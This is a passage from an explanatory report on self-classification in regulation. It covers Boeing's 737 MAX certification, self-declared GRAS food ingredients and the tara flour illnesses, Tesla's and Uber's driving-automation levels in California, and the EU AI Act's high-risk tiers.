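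The distinction is not entirely clear. The House committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and more training, and decided to describe it to outsiders as an extension of an older system. This is closer to gaming than to an honest mistake, because the description could lower both tiers without making the software safer.

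The two errors also reinforced each other. Boeing had rated the failure as major because it expected pilots to respond correctly, but the low training level meant that most had never heard of MCAS. Simulator training might not have covered a false activation, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented the first crash. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training for every pilot.

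### The criminal case

Under the 2021 settlement, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and $243.6 million of it a criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. They also charged the senior technical pilot with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. His lawyers argued that engineers had not told him about the change and that Boeing was using him as a scapegoat.

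The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* gives the later history. In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but the judge rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 the department instead agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and improved its compliance, and the judge dismissed the charge in November.

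Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment. Some of the victims' families opposed the deal, although Boeing's lawyer told an appeals court that more than 60 supported it, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. It held that prosecutors had consulted the families properly, and that the victims' rights law gave it no power to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest. The court refused a rehearing on 22 May, and its decision took effect in June.

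Boeing therefore admitted to the deception but has no criminal conviction for it. In one of the civil cases against the company, a federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

### Can regulators do without delegation?

Boeing had about 1,500 people in the unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliners. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA initially delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing and later delegated more, including safety documents related to MCAS. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who were supposed to act for the FAA.

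Even so, the reviewers did not recommend ending delegation. Most aviation authorities use it, because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand a new design best. American regulators have relied on it since the 1940s. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in 2020 that the system was sound, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer.

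The safety record is the best argument for delegation. Over the five years before the review, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 million to 3 million flights, and American airlines had one passenger death in more than ten years. The MAX had two fatal crashes in well under a million flights. Flying can evidently be very safe under delegation, but airline safety also depends on training, maintenance and air traffic control, so the overall record is weak evidence of how many checks a manufacturer can safely do itself. The MCAS documents suggest a more specific limit on delegation. The FAA needed to know enough about the system to decide whether it could leave the checking to Boeing, and the reviewers concluded that the FAA did not know enough.

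### The 2020 reform

Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Before the FAA delegates the safety assessment for critical features of a new airliner, or a finding that their design complies, it must now check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and must report later changes that affect what they have told the agency. The FAA also individually approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers can face penalties for interfering with them.

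These duties directly address the MCAS failures, and the FAA has become more demanding. In 2021 it refused to let Boeing's 777X move to the next stage of certification, partly because the aircraft had pitched unexpectedly during a test flight. In 2024 it updated its rule on system safety assessments, acting on advice an expert group gave in 2001.

An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still affect the pay and layoff ranking of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The panel also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

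A month earlier, a panel covering an unused exit had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Workers had left out the bolts that held it in place, so the accident revealed a failure of factory inspection and is weak evidence of how Boeing now grades its designs. In 2019, the FAA had taken back the final safety check on each new MAX. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing do some of those checks again, in alternate weeks.

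It will take a long time to tell from crash statistics whether the reform works, because a new model making 200,000 flights a year would have a fatal crash only about once in 12 to 15 years at the earlier worldwide rate. A better early sign is how the FAA and Boeing treat assumptions about pilots. On the MAX, the engine's anti-icing system can overheat the casing around the engine inlet if pilots leave it on for more than five minutes in dry air, and pieces could break off. In 2023 the FAA told pilots to switch it off in time, and Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that it could certify a smaller version, the MAX 7, before fixing the fault. The exemption would again have made a pilot's memory the main safeguard. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, after the Alaska Airlines accident and objections from a senator, and agreed to redesign the part before the MAX 7 was certified.

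## Food ingredients that companies declare safe themselves

An American food company can put a new ingredient in the lighter of two legal tiers and sell it without ever telling the FDA, which oversees most food. The FDA therefore doesn't know how many such ingredients Americans eat. By contrast, although Boeing's employees graded many of the 737 MAX's possible failures, the FAA still had to certify the aircraft before airlines could carry passengers in it.

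### Additives and exempt substances

A company needs the FDA's approval before it uses a new additive in food. But the law does not count a substance as an additive if it is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) for its intended use, so it needs no approval. Because the status depends on the use, the same substance can be in both tiers. Caffeine is GRAS in cola up to a set concentration, but in 2010 the FDA warned four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks that the caffeine in their products was an unapproved additive.

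On paper, the exempt tier is no easier to enter. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis from August 2026, explains that both tiers require a reasonable certainty of no harm, supported by evidence of the same quantity and quality. For a GRAS substance, the evidence must also be public and qualified experts must generally accept it. In effect, the rule uses expert agreement as a proxy for low risk. In practice, the FDA judges whether an additive is safe, while the company judges whether a substance is GRAS.

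Congress created the exemption in 1958 so that companies would not have to prove the safety of familiar ingredients, such as vinegar and flour (examples from Holland & Knight, 2026). A substance can still qualify through a long history of common use before 1958. But the law also let experts rely on scientific studies, for new ingredients as well as old ones, and companies came to use the scientific option for substances that hardly anyone had eaten before.

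The law did not require companies to tell the FDA about these decisions. From the 1970s a company could ask the agency to confirm a substance's status, but this was slow because the FDA had to issue a formal regulation each time. In 1997 the agency proposed a simpler voluntary notice, which it ran as a pilot from 1998 and made final in 2016. The company sends its reasoning, and the FDA replies either that it has no questions or that the notice does not give a sufficient basis for the conclusion. Many suppliers send a notice because food manufacturers like to see the FDA's letter before they buy an ingredient.

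### A determination without notice

Suppose a supplier wants to sell protein from a seed that Americans have not eaten before. It hires a consultant, who describes how the protein is made, estimates how much people would eat and collects the published toxicity studies. The supplier or the consultant then picks a few toxicologists and food scientists and pays them to review the file. If they agree that the protein is GRAS, they sign a statement. The supplier keeps the statement to show to customers who ask, and starts selling.

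The law does not require a panel, so a single employee of the supplier can conclude that the ingredient is safe. FDA guidance advises companies to check panel members for conflicts of interest, but the advice isn't binding. The FDA doesn't see the paperwork unless it learns about the ingredient in some other way, such as from reports of illness.

A company can also hire another panel if the first one refuses. If a doubtful ingredient has a 30% chance of satisfying any one panel, and the panels judge independently, a company willing to hire up to three has a 66% chance of finding one that will declare the ingredient safe. This resembles an issuer's search for a generous credit rating, though investors can at least see which agency gave the rating.

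A private determination is also hard to reconcile with the legal test, which requires scientists to generally agree that an ingredient is safe. Three experts may be right that a protein is safe, but their signatures are weak evidence of general agreement because most scientists in the field have never heard of the protein.

### Who chose the experts

*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the safety determination in 22.4% of them, an employee of a consulting firm hired by the manufacturer in 13.3%, and a panel selected by the manufacturer or its consultant in 64.3%. No determination was made by a standing panel selected by a third party.

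The 290 panels relied heavily on the same people. One person sat on 128 of them (44%), and 78% of the panels included at least one of the ten busiest experts. An expert who hopes to be invited again has a reason to avoid becoming known for refusing to declare ingredients safe. MPR News' *How the food industry relies on scientists with Big Tobacco ties* (2015) quotes Laura MacCleery, a lawyer at a consumer group, calling the panel members "industry-hired guns".

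In NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are 'ubiquitous' in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, a defender of the system replied that critics should be pleased to see a distinguished toxicologist and former journal editor on so many panels. Few people have the necessary expertise, and even a company that wants a sound decision would choose from the same few. The study measured financial ties rather than mistakes, so it cannot show that any of the 451 substances was unsafe. It also covers only decisions that companies chose to show the FDA. Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023), in *Out of balance*, concluded that the conflicts had persisted, although two of the three had also worked on the earlier study.

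### What the FDA cannot see

In 2011 Neltner and other researchers estimated that companies were using about 1,000 substances that they had declared GRAS themselves without notifying the FDA. Pew Charitable Trusts (2013), a research and advocacy organisation that employed some of the researchers, used the same figure in its case for reform. The estimate is an informed guess based on interviews with people in the food industry and on public notices and reports.

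The FDA has no better count. In its economic analysis, the agency treated 1,000 as a minimum, assumed a maximum of 3,000 and used the midpoint, 2,000. That range excludes 1,740 flavourings that an expert panel convened by the flavour industry's trade association has evaluated as GRAS. Unlike most companies, the association publishes its panel's decisions, so the FDA knows what these substances are.

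By March 2025 the FDA had accepted 1,309 notices for review and finished with 1,215. It had no questions about 961 of these (79%) and found that only 23 gave an insufficient basis for considering the substance safe. In the other 231, the company asked the FDA to stop its evaluation. A company that expects a refusal can therefore avoid one by withdrawing its notice. *Your Review and Input Is Needed* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Haynes Boone, notes the FDA's concern that some companies may have then sold the substance anyway.

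If the substances the FDA has never seen had the same record, about 420 of the assumed 2,000 would have failed to get a clean letter. The true share could be higher, because a company with weak evidence has more reason not to notify the FDA. But the lack of a clean letter does not mean a substance is dangerous, since some companies withdraw a notice to add data and file again.

GAO's *Food Safety* (2010), an audit for Congress, concluded that the FDA's oversight did not help ensure the safety of all new GRAS decisions. The agency reviewed only the decisions that companies sent in. It had not told companies how to document the others, and it did not check whether those decisions had been made properly. GAO recommended that the FDA find a way to require every company that makes a GRAS decision to report at least basic information about it. (EU lawmakers faced a similar choice about whether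 providers should have to register AI systems they judge not high-risk; see "AI laws that sort systems by use".) *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) found that the FDA had addressed only a few of the audit's criticisms.

GAO also found that the FDA had not systematically reconsidered older GRAS substances since the 1980s. Between 2004 and 2008 the FDA received 11 petitions raising concerns about substances such as salt and the trans fats in partially hydrogenated oils, and it had decided only one by the time of the audit. In 2013 the agency estimated that further cuts in trans fat could prevent 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year, and in 2015 it ruled that the oils were no longer GRAS. This was drift, since the oils stayed in the same tier as the science changed. Compulsory notices would not have solved the problem, because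 the FDA already knew the oils were in food.

### Tara flour

Tara gum and tara flour come from different parts of the seed of a small Peruvian tree. Food companies have long used the gum as a thickener, and its safety is well established. The flour is made from the germ and is rich in protein. In 2022 the American company Daily Harvest used tara flour in a frozen product called French Lentil and Leek Crumbles. According to Marler Blog's *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (2026), by a lawyer for many of the victims, a Peruvian mill produced the flour, a Colorado firm imported it and a Minnesota manufacturer put it in the product.

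Daily Harvest distributed about 28,000 packs between 28 April and 17 June 2022. Customers began reporting stomach pain, jaundice and liver damage, and the company recalled the product in June. FDA's *Investigation of Adverse Event Reports* (2022) lists 393 reports of illness, with 133 people hospitalized and no deaths. Marler's firm says that nearly 40 of its clients, some of whom were made ill by another product containing tara flour, lost their gallbladders.

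Nobody had sent the FDA a notice about tara flour. According to Marler, the FDA asked for records showing that the company had concluded the flour was GRAS, and received none. The company may have made no determination at all, rather than one that relied on a flawed panel or biased expert. When companies can keep their decisions private, the regulator cannot tell a bad decision from a missing one until it asks for the records.

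In April 2024, almost two years after the recall, FDA toxicologists finished their own review, *Regulatory status and review of available information pertaining to tara protein/flour*. They found no record of anyone adding tara flour to food before 1958. They also searched for safety evidence and found 30 publications, but none supported its use in food. An unpublished rat study was too short and used doses that were too low. The FDA concluded that tara flour was not GRAS and was therefore an unapproved additive, which made it illegal in food.

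This conclusion did not depend on what caused the illnesses. Food Safety News' *FDA says tara flour was likely behind illnesses tied to Daily Harvest* (2023) reported that the agency suspected the flour, as Daily Harvest did. But in May 2024 the FDA (2024) said it had found no evidence that tara flour caused the outbreak. Researchers had shown that a high dose of baikiain, an amino acid in the flour, affected the livers of mice, while others suggested that a batch of the flour might have been contaminated with a rare metal. The best circumstantial evidence against the flour is that some people also suffered liver injuries after drinking a different company's smoothie, which contained tara flour but no lentils or leeks.

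People noticed the problem quickly because the illness was unusual and struck soon after the meal. The FDA received about one report for every 71 packs distributed. Slower harms are much harder to find. Suppose ten million people eat an ingredient that raises their yearly risk of a heart attack from 0.30% to 0.31%. It would cause 1,000 heart attacks a year on top of the 30,000 that would have happened anyway, and no doctor or patient would have reason to suspect the ingredient.

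### The case for the voluntary system

Companies have reasons to be careful even when no regulator reviews their ingredients. A food that makes people ill can lead to a recall and lawsuits, as it did for Daily Harvest. The FDA can also act after a product goes on sale. Its *Post-market Determinations* lists substances the agency has found not to be GRAS, such as kava and melatonin. If the agency had to approve every minor ingredient, it would have less time for the ones that matter. The American Feed Industry Association, which represents animal feed makers, credits the GRAS pathway with decades of safe ingredients, according to PetfoodIndustry.

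Lawsuits and recalls work best against harms that victims can trace to a product, as in the tara flour case. They do little to deter a company from using an ingredient that slightly raises the risk of a common disease. The decades of apparently safe use are reassuring about sudden, severe illness, but much less so about slow harms, because these are hard to trace to an ingredient.

A stronger objection to compulsory notices, published in Food Safety Magazine, is that the FDA often fails to act on what it already knows. The agency declared delta-8 THC, an intoxicating cannabis compound, to be an unsafe additive, but only sent warning letters to the companies involved. More notices would not help much if the FDA lacked the staff or the will to follow them up.

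Consumer and environmental groups challenged the voluntary system in court, arguing that the FDA had handed its job to the companies it regulates. Akin Gump's *A New Recipe for GRAS?* recounts that a federal court in New York upheld the system on 30 September 2021. The court held that the law did not oblige the FDA to require notices, and that the agency had kept its power to act against unsafe substances. It did not rule on how well the system protected people.

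### The proposal to require notices

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending companies' ability to declare ingredients GRAS without telling it. The result, which the health department (HHS) announced on 10 August 2026, is more modest. Companies could still make the decision themselves but would have to notify the FDA, which would list the notices in a public inventory. The FDA estimates the cost at about $10.5 million a year over ten years, but it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

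Under the proposed rule, companies could start selling before they notified the FDA and continue during its review, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026). The FDA does not say that failing to notify would in itself break the law. According to Marler, the agency would only consider the failure when deciding which substances to review first. He supports the rule but argues that it would not have kept tara flour off the market.

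For a limited time, a company could use a shorter form for substances already on sale. The company would name the substance, describe its uses and show that it was already on the market, without submitting the safety evidence. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, calls this omission a major gap (CSPI (2026)). The forms would still give the FDA its first list from which to pick substances to check.

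A court might still strike the rule down. In 2016 the FDA said it had no express authority to require notices, and Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) notes that the agency now relies on implied authority. The 2021 judgment does not settle whether the FDA has that authority, because a law that permits a voluntary system does not necessarily authorise a compulsory one. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law that requires notices.

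FDA officials defended the proposal at a public webinar in October (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). The public can comment until 9 December 2026. Notices remain voluntary until the FDA issues a final rule. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026) says the rule would take effect 60 days after the final rule is issued, and companies would then have 18 months to comply. Marler expects the duty to notify to begin in 2029 at the earliest.

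## Driver assistance or self-driving: automation levels for cars

A carmaker chooses the tier for its own driving software, as an American food company does when it declares an ingredient safe, but the carmaker has to tell customers which tier it chose. If it says a driver must supervise the software, the feature counts as driver assistance and nobody needs a special permit to use it. California requires a permit even to test a car on public roads if the maker says the software can drive unsupervised, so two cars that behave alike in traffic can be subject to very different requirements.

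### Six levels and one legal line

The tiers come from SAE International, an engineering association. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by how the person and the software divide the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | – |
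| 1 | Shared | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Software | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Software | Software | Person, when the car asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Software | Software | Software | Wherever a typical driver could go |

The legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without being asked. At Level 3, the software does all the driving under stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person may stop watching but must be ready to take over when asked.

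SAE did not design the levels as risk tiers. It says Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2 and that a level implies no judgment about how well a feature performs. Lawmakers who attach duties to the levels add the assumption that a supervising human makes a car less dangerous. Congress made a similar assumption when it exempted medical software whose advice a doctor can check.

### How a feature gets its level

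According to SAE, levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. A level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. The EU AI Act likewise relies on a system's intended purpose (see "AI laws that sort systems by use").

Suppose two carmakers install the same software, which can turn left across city traffic. A passenger could not tell the two features apart on an uneventful trip. But the first maker tells owners to watch the road and be ready to brake, so its feature is Level 2. The second says the car will handle everything, including its own failures, so its feature is Level 4.

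Federal guidance from September 2016 let manufacturers choose which automation level to assign to their vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would review their choices and tell them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

### What a company must do from Level 3

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and general use. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough (Automotive Fleet's *California Adopts Sweeping New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*). To carry passengers, it also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission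 (CPUC).

Permit holders have had to report annually how often a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or other concern. The California DMV warns against using these "disengagement" reports to compare companies. A company that tests on hard roads with cautious drivers will report more disengagements than one that tests on empty roads. The DMV therefore proposed replacing them with reports of specific events, such as system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. According to Movemnt, a transport news site, the reporting rules don't cover testing below Level 3.

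The state can also restrict a permit after issuing it. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after they entered construction zones (Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

Federal crash reporting rules are stricter for self-driving systems than for driver assistance. Under the version of NHTSA's order that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a Level 2 crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. From Level 3 upwards, it must also report minor crashes likely to cause more than $1,000 of damage. The reports don't give crash rates, because companies need not say how far their cars drove. Makers whose cars send back crash data automatically also learn of more crashes than makers that rely on complaints.

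### Uber's cars in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee ready to take over. The same day, California's DMV ordered the company to stop until it had a testing permit (Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016)). Uber refused. It argued that the permit rules covered only fully autonomous cars and that its own technology resembled features already on sale (Reed's *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (2016)).

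The disagreement was about the word "capability". California's current rules, as quoted in CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), define an autonomous vehicle as one whose technology can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Uber's cars could not yet do that safely, so Uber could argue that the literal definition did not cover them. But on that reading, no prototype would need a testing permit until it could drive safely on its own, and the state's permit for testing with a safety driver would have had almost no purpose.

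SAE's 2021 text, written after the dispute, supports the DMV. It assigns a test car the level of the product its maker intends to build, so a Level 4 design does not become Level 2 when a test driver supervises it.

No court settled the question. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles, and invited the company to apply for a permit (KQED). Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which didn't require a permit, and obtained a California permit the following March.

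### What Tesla told the regulator

Tesla sold its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" but told California that they were Level 2. In November 2020, it wrote to the DMV that a test version for city streets could not recognise or respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles or debris, among other things (Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021)). In a second letter, in December, Tesla said that it did not expect changes that would make the system responsible for all the driving, and that the final release would still be Level 2, according to The Deep Dive, a business news site.

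Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021. When California DMV officials asked about this in March 2021, a Tesla engineer told them that Musk's statement did not match "engineering reality". According to the officials' notes (California DMV, 2021), Tesla considered itself "firmly in L2". The engineer said the cars would need to go one or two million miles between driver interventions to reach a higher level. The test fleet of 824 cars had driven about 153,000 miles in total.

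Tesla was already recording when drivers switched the feature off or it failed, which the engineer called "disengagements". A permit holder would have had to report such events to the state, but Tesla had committed only to seek a permit if it developed a Level 3 feature. Tesla was therefore judging when its own heavier duties should begin.

In January 2022 the DMV was "revisiting" its view that Tesla's test software fell outside its rules, Hawkins reported for The Verge, but Tesla kept its Level 2 classification.

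The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman argued in 2022 that Tesla's test software was really a Level 4 design under development, which would put Tesla's customers in much the same position as Uber's test drivers. Musk's public statements support that reading of Tesla's intent, but Tesla's letters to the DMV support the opposite one, and a rule based on declared intent works badly when a company's declarations conflict.

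### The ruling on Tesla's marketing

California eventually acted against Tesla's marketing instead of the classification. From May 2021, two months after the call with the DMV, Tesla said on its website its system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading, and the DMV adopted that finding in December 2025 (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

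The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" and avoid the dealer suspension. Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, but the company dropped the disputed marketing and avoided the suspension, according to Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site. Tesla had already renamed the more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

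The decision treated the Level 2 classification as correct. The advertising was misleading because the cars could not drive themselves. Tesla therefore had to make its marketing match that classification, but its duties as a tester of automated cars did not change.

### A robotaxi company with a chauffeur's permit

In July 2025 Tesla began a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with a human driver in every car. It operates under a charter permit, the kind limousine companies hold. A senior CPUC official confirmed in March 2026 that this was not an autonomous service, so it was not subject to the reporting rules that apply to Waymo (Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* (2026)). Yet Tesla (2025) told the CPUC that its drivers had used Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at some point on almost all of the first 40,000 rides.

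Since 2014, Tesla has also held a DMV permit to test autonomous cars with a safety driver, but that permit does not let it charge fares (ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*). CBT News, a car-trade outlet, reports that Tesla logged 562 autonomous test miles in California from 2016 to 2025, and none after 2019. In December 2026 Tesla was still not on the state's list of autonomous passenger permits, according to an AI-generated article based on public information (洗车日's *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？*, 2026).

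Elsewhere Tesla does claim to have moved from driver assistance to self-driving. Its fleet had driven a million unsupervised miles by September 2026 (TechRadar, *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'*). In some cities its robotaxi service includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals (Digital Journal, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026), so it cannot depend on a driver in the front seat. Nevada used its permit power cautiously. Tesla asked to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas and got 10, with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour and no airport pickups (Popa, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, 2026).

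The Californian service is legal, and its drivers are employees who can brake. It is regulatory arbitrage only if the drivers remove much less risk than regulators assume for the lighter tier.

### How well do people supervise?

Tesla told the California Public Utilities Commission that the driver "remains the primary safeguard". Its ride-service drivers take classroom and road training, and the car warns a driver who stops paying attention. If the driver does not respond, the software switches off for the rest of the trip. California also relies on human supervision when it lets companies test immature Level 4 cars with a safety driver.

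Tesla's safety figures are weaker than this argument. It reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, against one per 702,000 miles for American driving in general. But drivers have used Autopilot largely on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and in cars newer than average. Tesla had reported to NHTSA only three incidents from the ride service and blamed none on the software. But if the 40,000 rides averaged eight miles, they covered 320,000 miles, less than half the 702,000 miles per crash that Tesla gave for American driving in general.

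Tesla also cited insurance research that linked driver-assistance technology to fewer crashes. That research covered automatic emergency braking, lane-departure warnings and similar features, which warn the driver or intervene briefly. SAE excludes such features from its levels, so the research provides little evidence about people who watch while software drives continuously.

In an experiment at Volvo, published by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable system on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large garbage bag. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed while looking at the object, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but some apparently expected the car to react. The 28% is not a crash rate for real roads, because the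 researchers staged the failure.

NHTSA found a similar problem in crashes involving Autopilot. In an investigation closed in 2024, it had enough detail on 109 crashes to judge when the hazard became visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, which is longer than the four seconds Boeing allowed pilots to respond to a fault in the 737 MAX. The sample excludes cases where a driver took over in time to avoid a crash. MIT researchers recorded 21 Tesla drivers and found that they generally stayed alert enough to handle difficult moments, but rare lapses could easily fail to show up in so small a group.

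Professional safety drivers can fail too. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and also blamed Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers from becoming complacent. Requiring a permit like California's would not necessarily have prevented the death, because that permit also allowed testing with one safety driver.

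Better software can make drivers worse at supervising it. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them, so the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. An improved version makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has grown bored and catches 90%, so the car crashes just as often.

### Other ways to draw the line

Some governments have focused on marketing. A California law in force since 2023 bars carmakers from naming or describing a partly automated feature in a way that suggests the car is autonomous. In April 2025, after a fatal crash, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. Accurate names may help drivers understand their job, but they do not keep drivers attentive. A regulator could instead base the tier on a car's marketing,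 so that a company advertising a car as self-driving would need the permit for one, but the company could then avoid the permit by advertising more modestly.

Classifying cars by capability would follow the wording of California's definition more closely, but someone would have to measure that capability. An industry research report, *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, found that classifying a feature correctly requires the manufacturer's own description of how people should use it. A regulator could set a threshold in miles between interventions, the measure Tesla's engineer used, but a manufacturer could stay below it by programming the car to hand over control more often than necessary.

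Regulators can also put more duties on Level 2 itself, which makes the choice of level matter less. A United Nations regulation, applied by European countries and in effect since 2024, requires Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. In 2025 the CPUC asked whether ride services using Level 2 should need extra training, insurance or passenger consent. Tesla supported training and advance notice to passengers if companies could decide the details, but opposed any extra insurance requirement or restriction on Level 2. The commission's proposed decision of September 2026 covers permits, airports and purpose-built driverless vehicles, but leaves the Level 2 questions open.

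## AI laws that sort systems by use

The European Union's AI Act assigns most AI systems to a tier according to what the seller intends them to do. The seller is also the first to decide whether its system belongs in the heavily regulated tier. The EU has postponed the duties for that tier until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how sellers classify their systems under those duties. New York City's narrower law on hiring software has been in force since 2023, and employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

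### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The newest ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The second level covers high-risk systems, which are legal but must meet many requirements. The third covers systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are talking to a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties on everything else, such as spam filters. Separate rules for general-purpose models use training compute as one of their proxies (see "Tiers for the most capable AI models").

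The *provider* is the firm that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. A *deployer*, a company or public body that uses the system, has lighter duties.

Unlike the EU's rules for medical devices, the AI Act mostly doesn't require checks by notified bodies, which are independent certifiers. Of the uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need such a check. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, so the high-risk tier adds obligations but no independent check before sale.

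### Two routes to the high-risk tier

The European Commission's *Article 6*, which reproduces the classification rule as it stood before the 2026 amendments, sets out a first route to high-risk status for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and EU law must require a third party to assess the product. The AI's tier therefore depends on how the product is regulated, and medical software that needs a notified body under Rule 11 is generally high-risk under the AI Act. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), this route is meant only for AI that affects the safety of such products.

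Suppose a building's lifts use two AI programs. One stops the doors from closing on passengers, and the other decides which lift to send to which floor. The first is a safety component, but the second is not, provided that a malfunction would only make people wait longer.

The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only those uses count. In employment, the listed uses include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and deciding on promotions or dismissals.

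Whether a system has one of these uses depends on its *intended purpose*. The provider defines that purpose through its advertising and sales materials as well as its instructions and technical files. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote them.

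In California, Tesla could change its advertisements and keep its tier. Under the AI Act, advertisements are evidence about the tier itself.

A customer can also change a system's purpose. If a provider has clearly ruled out using its assistant for hiring, and an employer sets it up to rank applicants anyway, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. This assigns legal responsibility, but the authorities would still have to find out about the employer's use.

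### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can still decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, but only if the system meets at least one of four conditions.

| Condition | Example from the law or the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Polishing a text that a person has already drafted |
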